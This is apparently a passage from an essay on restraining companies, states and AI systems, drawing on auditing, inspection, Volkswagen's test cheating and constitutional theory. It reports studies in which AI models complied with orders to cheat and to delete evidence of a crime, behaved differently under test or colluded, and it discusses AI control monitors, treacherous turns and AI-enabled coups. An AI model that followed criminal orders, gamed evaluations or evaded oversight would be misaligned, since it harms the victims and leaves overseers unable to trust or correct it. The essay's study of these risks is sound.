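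Being needed protects workers only if they can also refuse to work. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved but still treated them terribly, because law and violence kept those people from withholding their work. Kulveit and colleagues convincingly describe something people would lose. It is harder to say how much elections and courts would still protect them, because no government has yet replaced most of the people who enforce election results and court rulings.

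### People and machines told to cheat

Researchers can already test part of this argument by checking whether machines refuse the orders that people refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of them using a die-roll game. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported each one, earning from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others handed the reporting to a machine.

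| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were much more willing to cheat when they could instruct a machine by setting a dial instead of spelling out the lie. A manager who sets a sales target without asking how her staff will meet it can also avoid asking for dishonesty explicitly. But unlike the machine, which complied, her staff may refuse.

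In a later experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a machine. In a die game, they did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. In a tax game, where cheating meant avoiding a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they would have earned more by complying. The four AI models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game.

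Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the instructions, which generally reduced cheating but usually did not end it. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the user's instructions, worked best. Such a ban is hard to use widely, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat will not add it. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to the warnings much more readily than the newer models did.

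The human agents were strangers who stood to lose only a few cents by refusing. Employees who could lose their jobs would probably obey more often, so the gap in obedience between people and machines could be smaller in a real company than in these games.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested a far more serious order. The study gave 16 AI models the job of monitoring staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, with the firm's profit as their main goal. In the story, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then writes to a colleague that he is stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the AI that he has taken care of the employee permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

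Each of the 16 models went through the story ten times. Twelve deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. In most of these responses, the model openly described the messages as evidence of a crime. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied. Models that refused to delete the messages did not always try to get help for the injured man. Only 16 of the 160 runs included such an attempt, and ten of those were GPT-5.2's.

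Rivasseau ran the tests in January 2026 on models released in 2024 and 2025, and the leading companies have since released newer ones. He also used a single artificial story, and small changes to it affected whether models complied. GPT-4.1 always complied with the final version but refused when the story mentioned murder outright. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the evidence of harm was subtler. The four models that refused may have recognized a test, or their training may have included similar stories, since Rivasseau based his on a published Anthropic experiment. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often AI would cover up crimes in real companies, but they show that most of these models could not be relied on to refuse a plainly criminal order.

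### Could trained refusal be more reliable than conscience?

One reply is that developers can train AI to refuse more reliably than people do. A model has no salary to lose, and its developer can test it thousands of times before deploying it. GPT-4.1 always deleted the evidence and GPT-5.2 never did, which suggests that refusal can improve a great deal from one model to the next.

Human conscience is also a fairly low standard. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks until they reached the highest level. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot Jewish civilians. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 accepted at first, according to the historian Christopher Browning. But disobedience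 can spread. When Milgram had two people posing as participants refuse first, only four of 40 real participants went on to the highest shock.

Copies of one AI model are likely to respond much more alike than five employees would. If the five employees were replaced by copies of a model that carried out 95 percent of orders to cheat, and the copies all responded the same way, an order that needed all five would go through 95 percent of the time. A model with dependable training would refuse in all five jobs, although teams of AI agents may drop ethical constraints that a single agent keeps. Even good training may not cover every kind of wrongdoing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to delete the evidence in all ten runs but carried out 98 percent of the instructions to cheat at dice.

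An employer who dislikes refusals can also choose a different model. A company that wanted the evidence deleted could have chosen any of a dozen models that Rivasseau tested. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent by its past reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

An employer can't easily change an employee's conscience. A bank that rents an AI model is in a somewhat similar position, because another company trained the model to refuse certain requests. But that company can train the refusals away, and so can anyone with the skill to modify a model released for download. Trained refusals therefore restrain an AI company's customers better than they restrain the company. The company's employees can still refuse, complain or leave, but *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the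 leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is the work many of those employees do.

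## What corporate law and regulation teach about constraining AI

If AI replaces employees who might have refused an order, people will depend more on restraints from outside the organization. Governments already impose several such restraints on companies, and each depends on the company having certain characteristics.

| Tool | How it restrains a company | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts make the company pay the people it harmed | Assets to lose, and an identity that lasts until the judgment |
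| Directors' duties | Courts can make directors pay for ignoring serious risks | People who fear for their money and reputation |
| Disclosure | The company must reveal facts that buyers, investors or officials can use | Someone who knows the facts, and a penalty for lying |
| Inspection | Officials visit, look for violations and order repairs | A place to visit, and equipment or records to examine |
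| Licensing | The company may not sell a product until a regulator approves it | A test that predicts how the product will behave later |
| Outside audit | Another firm checks what the company reports | An auditor who gains from being accurate |
| Dissolution | A court ends the company's legal existence | Nothing dangerous that can carry on without the company |

Most of these tools work on an AI company much as they do on any other, but they work badly on an AI model, which owns nothing and has no career to protect. Courts have therefore looked for a company to hold responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The same paper reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested highly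 capable models without adequate safeguards.

Directors' duties may become more important as companies hand decisions to AI. After three people died in an outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream, a Delaware court let a shareholder sue the company's directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), because the board had allegedly set up no system for monitoring food safety. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an AI agent unless its authority was limited and could be revoked. But suits over failed oversight are hard to win, because the shareholder has to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

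Dissolution is the corporate penalty that transfers least well to AI. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and much of its staff moved to other firms. If a court dissolved an AI developer, anyone who had downloaded its models could keep using them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An auditing firm can lose its certificate for a false report, and it may not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an honest auditor risks losing the client.

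Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another arrangement with the regulator's help by randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
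| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

Most of the factories made textiles, and an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged 24,000 were therefore probably not taking all the readings.

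Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When the colleges measured the same factories, 59 percent were over the limit. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where they attract little attention, for 73 percent of factories. Across all pollutants, they overstated the share of readings that met the standards by 29 percentage points, and the reform cut this to about 5 points. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

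Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system, and the dirtiest of them had cut their pollution the most. The regulator punishes the dirtiest factories hardest, and its threats were credible because it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the factories in the year before the experiment.

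Duflo and colleagues changed every part of the reform at once, so they cannot say which part mattered most. They argue that each part depends on the others. A factory could bribe an auditor whose readings nobody repeats, and an auditor who still had to win clients would profit from a reputation for leniency. The experiment covered only small and medium-sized factories in two regions, but it is unusually good evidence because it traced the reform's effects through to the factories' pollution.

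### Safety inspections in California

Regulators can also send their own staff to inspect workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous California industries that officials had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that they had not picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent, and the decline in injuries appeared to last at least five years.

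Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using companies' own injury logs because inspectors often make a company keep better logs, so its recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, recorded injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the regulator fined a few companies for poor record-keeping. A government that judged AI developers by how many incidents they reported would likewise punish those that reported most honestly.

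The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, but the sales estimate was imprecise and is consistent with anything from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise.

The study is also a little weaker than a true experiment. The US Department of Labor rated its causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers did not have the list from which officials had drawn the inspected workplaces and had to find comparable workplaces themselves. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) avoid much of this doubt in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, which examines a federal program that allocated some inspections at random. They found that randomly inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer serious injuries over the next five years. They estimate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to help choose which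 workplaces to inspect. Some random inspections are still valuable because researchers need them to measure what inspections achieve.

### Volkswagen's cars under test

Licensing depends on a test, and a company that knows the test can prepare for it. Every car sold in the United States needs an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars whose software could recognize an official test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognized a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

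During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Regulators found the software only because outsiders had tested the cars on the road. A team from West Virginia University ran the tests in 2014 with the International Council on Clean Transportation, and the results made regulators suspicious, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

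Once the fraud was public, several tools for restraining companies worked together. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. That was about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees, and the company had to accept an independent monitor.

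An AI model might behave well only under test without anyone having planned it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can behave differently when they are being tested. Investigators could search Volkswagen's software for the instructions that cheated the test and question the people who wrote them. A model learns its behavior in training, so there may be no such instructions to find and no engineer who knows about the behavior. Evaluators therefore need something like the West Virginia researchers' road measurements, such as records of what a model does in ordinary use. Unannounced tests would help less if the model could still tell that they were tests.

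### Why rules and objectives leave gaps

Even a test conducted honestly can check only what somebody thought to specify. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a designer gives an AI system with an employment contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what to do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, writing more terms is expensive, and courts cannot verify every detail.

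Suppose a company pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in his path. His contract doesn't mention vases, but he walks around the vase because he knows that his employer would be angry if he broke it and that a court would expect reasonable care. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but that wouldn't protect a laptop or a child in the robot's path.

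A worker's contract works because laws, customs and other people's disapproval fill its gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that, like the worker, can consult these outside norms when its instructions don't cover a situation. This is more promising than trying to write a complete objective, but an AI can know a norm without following it. In Rivasseau's experiment, most of the models that deleted evidence for a chief executive openly described it as evidence of a crime.

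LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that if a company could earn more without a law, its most profitable legal conduct is typically at the edge of what that law allows. A small mistake in the law can then permit serious harm. They suggest relying more on broad principles, such as a duty to do no harm, and letting people judge whether a company has complied.

The true emissions of Gujarat's factories, however, did not cluster just below the limit, and many were far above it. A company stops at the edge of the law only if someone enforces it. Otherwise, breaking the law may be more profitable, by the same deterrence inequality that applied to DuPont. Principles also have drawbacks. A company cannot be sure in advance what a judge will decide, and a regulator that has come to serve the industry can bend a vague principle more easily than a numerical limit.

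### Giving AI agents something to lose

One response is to give AIs the assets and identity they lack. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Months later, FBI agents tell the user that his network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

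Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs to establish. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human behind it, much like the rule that banks must know their customers. Thick identity picks out lasting agents with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that caused the harm. The authors compare the AI with an employee who commits a murder. The employer may be partly to blame, but it would be strange if the law could punish only the employer, since the employee could have prevented the murder most easily.

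Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents.

Agents need resources to achieve almost any goal, so the managers would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent and would avoid harming people, because paying damages would leave it with less to spend on its goals.

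The argument from incentives is stronger than the one from selection. Among listed companies, older firms were no less likely to disappear than younger ones, so failure does not seem to have eliminated badly organized firms very effectively. A-corps might fail faster, but nobody has tried them.

A fine also cannot take more than an A-corp owns. Suppose an A-corp can gain $20,000 by doing something that causes $1 million of damage, with a 50 percent chance of being caught and fined for the full amount. An A-corp that owns $1 million expects to lose $500,000 and refrains, but one that owns $30,000 expects to lose only $15,000 and goes ahead. Lawmakers could require each A-corp to hold more money or buy insurance, or they could make its owners pay the rest. Making owners pay would bring back the reliance on human liability that A-corps are supposed to reduce.

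The law professor Lynn LoPucki argues for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he thinks they would be useful mainly to criminals and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could enforce a requirement to use A-corps at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. That seems workable for businesses that need American customers, but less so for an agent whose only goal is to steal from them.

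They also discuss the objection that A-corps treat software too much like people. This is fairly easy to answer, because fines can deter a company whether or not it has feelings. Two other objections are harder to answer. An AI might obey the law while it is weak and stop once it has enough resources to escape punishment, which AI researchers call a treacherous turn. A-corps might also become rich enough to push humans out of economic and political power. In the theory of instrumental convergence, an AI's drive to acquire resources is a danger. The A-corp uses that drive to control the AI, which works only as long as courts can actually take the resources away.

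### Penalties in a simulated market

Pierucci and colleagues want to restrain groups of AI agents while they work, instead of relying only on training. They propose a "governance graph", a set of rules that specifies who may act, what a monitor can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how to record and review the evidence.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), tests this on agents that can collude by dividing a market between them. A simple example shows why they might. Two firms can each make two products for $10 a unit, and each product's price is $100 minus $1 for every unit of it for sale.

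| | Compete in both products | Make one product each |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output | 30 units of each product | 45 units of one product |
| Price | $40 | $55 |
| Each firm's total profit | $1,800 | $2,025 |

Each firm gains $225 by staying out of the other's market, and buyers pay $15 more per unit. If a monitor catches the firms half the time, fining each one more than $450 makes the arrangement unprofitable on average.

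The experiment ran the market in three ways. In the first, nobody governed the agents. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion. In the third, a system enforced the governance graph during the run and kept a log whose old entries it could not alter. The researchers measured collusion by how far the agents specialized and how concentrated the markets became. Enforcement reduced collusion compared with both no governance and the written ban.

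This fits the finding by Köbis and colleagues that telling machines not to cheat left some cheating in place. But the experiment by Pierucci and colleagues is an easy case for enforcement. The researchers could measure every sale in their artificial market, whereas real agents might coordinate through hidden messages, a danger they discuss. The penalties also worked on agents with a profit to protect, and an agent with another goal might accept the fine.

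### Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

Three measures from 2026 rely on outsiders to examine AI companies. Illinois requires annual audits. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has pledged to do the same.

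A legal duty like Illinois's prevents a company from skipping the audit when the results might be embarrassing. But the duty is not enough by itself. Gujarat had compulsory annual audits, with rotation of auditors and penalties for lying, and 29 percent of readings still falsely showed compliance. If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, the auditors will have the same reason to please them as Gujarat's auditors had to please their clients. The state could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

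Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work, because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI. Many of them may also hope for jobs or contracts from the companies they examine. This makes the repeated tests more important, because they can expose a lenient auditor even when no other auditor is available.

The White House accord is weaker because nobody can enforce it in court. A company that picks its own auditor under a voluntary agreement can also drop the auditor or leave the agreement. The board committee might still help, since directors who receive a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But Gujarat's factories cut their pollution when accurate reports went to a regulator that could shut off their electricity, and the accord gives no official comparable power.

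Embedded evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They might read internal records and watch how models behave in ordinary work, which makes them the most promising answer to the Volkswagen problem. But working so closely with the company could also bias them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suspect that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The evaluators would be more independent if a central fund paid them, someone outside the company appointed them, and the company could not remove them or edit what they published.

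Someone also has to decide what the auditors should look for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that an AI system can be transparent and work as designed while serving one group at the expense of another. An accurate audit could confirm that a model does what its developer and customers want but miss how it affects everyone else. Gujarat's auditors checked factories against legal limits that the government had set to protect people outside them. If AI companies write their own safety standards, even auditors they neither choose nor pay will only be checking whether the companies meet standards they set for themselves.

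## Constitutional limits on states as a model for limiting AI

Accurate audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could shut off a factory's electricity. A national government has no regulator above it and controls the police and the army, so its limits have to come from the division of its powers and from what citizens and officials do when it oversteps. Some AI researchers have borrowed ideas from constitutions because they expect a similar problem with AI systems too powerful for an ordinary regulator to stop.

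### Madison's design problem

James Madison defended the proposed American constitution to New York newspaper readers in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He wrote that when people govern other people, the government's designers must first make it strong enough to control the governed and then force it to control itself. He considered elections the main restraint but thought experience had shown the need for others.

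One constitutional limit on states is the separation of powers, which has different bodies make laws, carry them out and judge disputes. Madison thought the members of each body needed both the means to resist the other bodies and a personal reason to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He therefore wanted members to depend as little as possible on the other bodies for their appointment or pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because he thought a judge with a job for life would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed him.

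Madison also wanted each defense to match the threat. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favored splitting it into two chambers chosen in different ways. Federalism added a second level of government, so that the states and the national government could check each other. And he expected a large country to contain so many interests and religious sects that a majority would rarely unite to oppress the rest.

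Another way to protect minorities is to have a ruler who does not depend on society, such as a hereditary monarch. Madison called this "a precarious security", because such a ruler might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

His design requires officials who want to protect the powers of their own offices and are strong enough to do so, but they need not be unusually good.

### Why a ruler keeps a promise

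In 1617 King James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then stopped paying interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent and did not repay the principal until 1628. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked how such a ruler could make a credible commitment, a promise people can believe because the ruler will still have good reason to keep it later.

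Concern for his reputation can make a ruler repay his debts, but it can fail when he needs money most. Suppose a king owes £100,000, and being able to borrow again is worth £15,000 a year to him. If he values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, defaulting costs him £15,000 × δ/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9 the loss is £135,000, so he repays. If a war threatens his throne and δ falls to 0.8, the loss is £60,000, so he defaults. He would repay again if defaulting also carried a risk of losing his throne, and he counted that risk as a £50,000 loss.

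After the revolution of 1688 removed James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. According to North and Weingast, the new king, William III, accepted these limits partly because Parliament's side had already removed two kings and might remove him too. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to fight France.

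Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s, although a much larger debt would normally worry lenders. The rise in lending is good evidence that lenders trusted the government more. The fall in interest rates is harder to attribute to the Glorious Revolution, since it took decades, and the economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that Britain's borrowing costs long remained high and volatile. Parliament represented people with property, so the new limits protected creditors much more directly than they protected the many people who could not vote.

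A ruler may want limits on his own power because they help him recruit supporters. *The Autocratic Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who promises to reward his supporters but is tempted to cheat them once he has won. Supporters expect this, so few will join a leader whom nobody can judge. He can recruit more by organizing them into a court that could depose him. But this reason to accept a court lasts only while he needs supporters.

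### A constitution as a signal to resist

Citizens who could defeat a ruler together may still do nothing because each is afraid to act alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. For example, a ruler might take $3 from each of two groups. Resisting costs a group $1 and succeeds only if both resist.

| | The other group resists | The other group stays quiet |
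|---|---|---|
| This group resists | loses $1 | loses $4 |
| This group stays quiet | loses $3 | loses $3 |

Each group should resist only if it expects the other to resist. A constitution can create that expectation by marking in advance which acts everyone will treat as a violation. Game theorists call such a marker a focal point. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) discusses a family of theories in which law works this way.

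The problem is harder when the ruler takes $3 from one group and gives $1 of it to the other. The second group gains by staying quiet, and will help the first only if it expects to need the same help later. Something similar happened in England in the 1680s, when the Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to keep out the opposition Whigs. Those towns then elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of whom was a Whig. The Crown's supporters tolerated this until James II turned on them too, and then both sides joined to remove him.

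Such cooperation is hard to maintain. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) write in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that most national constitutions last less than two decades. They argue that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, so that losing an election does not threaten anyone with ruin.

### Which constitutional rights change what governments do

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 to test whether written rights affect how governments behave. According to Dyevre's *Empirical Constitutional Studies* (2023), they compared how governments behaved before and after adding a right, and compared these governments with others that had not changed their constitutions.

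Constitutional rights to free speech, free movement, education and health care were not associated with better outcomes, and neither were bans on torture. The rights to form unions and political parties and to practice a religion were. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, attribute the difference to organizations. A union that loses its right to bargain has members, money and a strong reason to fight back, while a person who loses the right to speak may have nobody to organize a protest. Chilton and Versteeg found that organizations could sometimes use these rights even under authoritarian governments, but compare rights to speed bumps because a determined government can still get its way.

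They also ran survey experiments on whether people react when they learn that a policy is unconstitutional. Telling Turks that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution barely changed support for the ban, and telling Americans the same about torturing terrorism suspects also had little effect. These results count against the simplest version of Weingast's idea, that a clear text is enough to make citizens resist together, and suggest that somebody probably has to organize them as well.

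The evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of right is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Countries with strong unions may be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, and comparing similar countries cannot fully rule this out. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, Linos questions how rights are sorted into the two kinds, since newspapers often defend free speech and hospitals often defend the right to health. Chilton and Versteeg answer that unions and churches keep their members loyal with benefits that outsiders do not get.

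### A famine without correction

China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in 1958 to industrialize the country and collectivize its farms, shows how much harm a state can do when nobody can correct its targets. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the countryside during the famine that followed. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, a pattern they did not see in other years. They trace it to the government's grain collection system, which took a larger share from more productive regions based on expected harvests and could not adjust the amount when actual harvests were smaller.

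Suppose two villages each need 100 tons of grain, and the harvest is 10 percent smaller than the government expected.

| Tons of grain | Productive village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 250 | 150 |
| Government's quota | 130 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 225 | 135 |
| Grain left | 95 | 105 |

The villages still have 200 tons between them, which is exactly enough, but people in the more productive one go hungry. Moving five tons of the quota from one village to the other would feed everyone.

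Local officials made the problem worse by exaggerating their harvests, and people who knew the truth had good reason to keep quiet. In 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a letter to China's leader, Mao Zedong, and lost his post.

According to *Democracies and Famines* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that no functioning multiparty democracy has ever had a famine. He thought democracy prevents famines because a free press spreads news of hunger, opposition politicians use it against the government, and voters can remove leaders who do nothing.

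Critics of Sen's claim point to Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Defenders can reply that Bihar was not a true famine or that Niger's democracy was not functioning, but the claim has little content if a country stops counting as a democracy whenever it has a famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) names Kenya, which had not been a democracy, as the only African country to have avoided famine since independence. This does not contradict Sen, who did not claim that only democracies avoid famine.

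It is easier to defend the weaker claim that elections and a free press make a famine on China's scale much less likely. These institutions work less well against slower harm. Sen and Jean Drèze estimated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference caused more deaths every eight years than China's famine had.

### Dividing power among AI systems and the people who command them

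In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research applied something like Madison's approach to AI. They assumed that a capable model might hide harmful code in its work. A weaker, trusted model checked the code and sent the most suspicious pieces to people. They also tried using a second copy of the capable model as the checker. Because two copies might cooperate, the researchers tested the checker on harmful code they had planted.

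Madison's conditions help identify how using AIs to check other AIs could fail. He wanted each body to have little say in choosing the others, but one developer may train both the worker and the checker. Three checkers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would all miss the same attack only 0.1 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but three copies with the same blind spots could miss the full 10 percent. Madison also wanted defenses that matched the threat, and a weak trusted checker may fall behind as the model it watches improves. Unlike Madison's officeholders, an AI checker does not need ambition, which is an advantage if a system that wants to protect its own power would itself be dangerous.

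Dividing power among AI systems would not help much if one person commanded them all. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a head of state or a company executive could use loyal AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials a coup normally requires. They recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most powerful systems. A developer could also require two people from different departments to approve dangerous instructions, though this works only if neither can change the rule alone.

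### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a document, which it calls a constitution, describing how its AI model Claude should think and behave. Anthropic uses it to train Claude. Most of it explains values and reasons, but it also contains a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if the order comes from Anthropic.

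Anthropic's constitution for Claude, like a state's, takes priority over more specific rules and sets some limits that ordinary instructions cannot override. It is also public, so outsiders can notice when Claude violates it and complain together, much as Weingast's citizens might. Anthropic concedes that "constitution" is an imperfect name, and the document differs greatly from a state's constitution.

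| | US Constitution | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Delegates from the states, with approval by state conventions | Anthropic, with comments from outside experts and Claude models |
| Who amends it | Usually two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Anthropic |
| Who interprets it | Courts whose judges the president cannot dismiss | Claude in each conversation, and Anthropic in training |
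| Who enforces it | Courts, rival branches, states and voters | Anthropic, mainly through training |

Anthropic therefore combines the powers that Madison wanted to separate. It also says that the document covers its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so users of other models cannot assume the same limits apply.

Letting the public help write the rules would solve part of this problem. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, then trained a model on the result. But the participants had no power to stop Anthropic from replacing their principles later. If Chilton and Versteeg are right, a promise to users in general will also be hard to enforce, because no organization depends on it. A promise to give a particular union, newspaper or safety institute continued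 access to information may last longer, because that organization would notice immediately if the company broke it.

### Can designers replace the balance of power?

The main objection to the constitutional model is that written limits have worked where rulers needed people who could fight back or refuse. North and Weingast think the English Crown would very likely have kept its power with a standing army. A ruler with an obedient AI army would be in an even stronger position, because he would need fewer supporters and so have less reason to accept Myerson's court. If an AI system itself became much stronger than everyone else, a threat to remove it would not be credible.

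The best reply is that designers can choose an AI's dispositions in a way no founder could choose an official's. Madison assumed that officials would be ambitious and built his system around that. A developer can try to train a model that does not want power, and the wide differences between models in Rivasseau's experiment suggest that such training could help.

This reply is strong against the idea that AI must have a king's ambitions. It is weaker as a solution to the whole problem, because developers cannot yet confirm that a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it has real power. It also leaves the developer able to change the model's dispositions. Anthropic tells Claude that it may refuse to take part in wrongdoing but must not use deception or sabotage to resist retraining or shutdown. Claude is therefore in a similar position to English judges before 1688, who could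 rule against the king but could then be replaced by him.

If Claude had a judge's security and its training had gone wrong, nobody could correct it, and it would become the power independent of society that Madison distrusted. It would be safer to keep the model correctable but require the developer to get an outside body's consent before weakening the model's refusal to help with a seizure of power. Parliament's veto over changes to loans worked in a similar way. The outside body would need a way to verify which model the developer was running and enough power to stop the developer from running another.

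## How advanced AI differs from human institutions

Parliament could restrain the English Crown partly because a king thinks no faster than anyone else, cannot copy himself and needs other people to fight for him. An advanced AI might have none of these limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky listed these differences and several others in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which compares companies with a paperclip maximizer. Because the paperclip maximizer is hypothetical, each difference needs checking against AI systems that exist.

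### Airliners and Go

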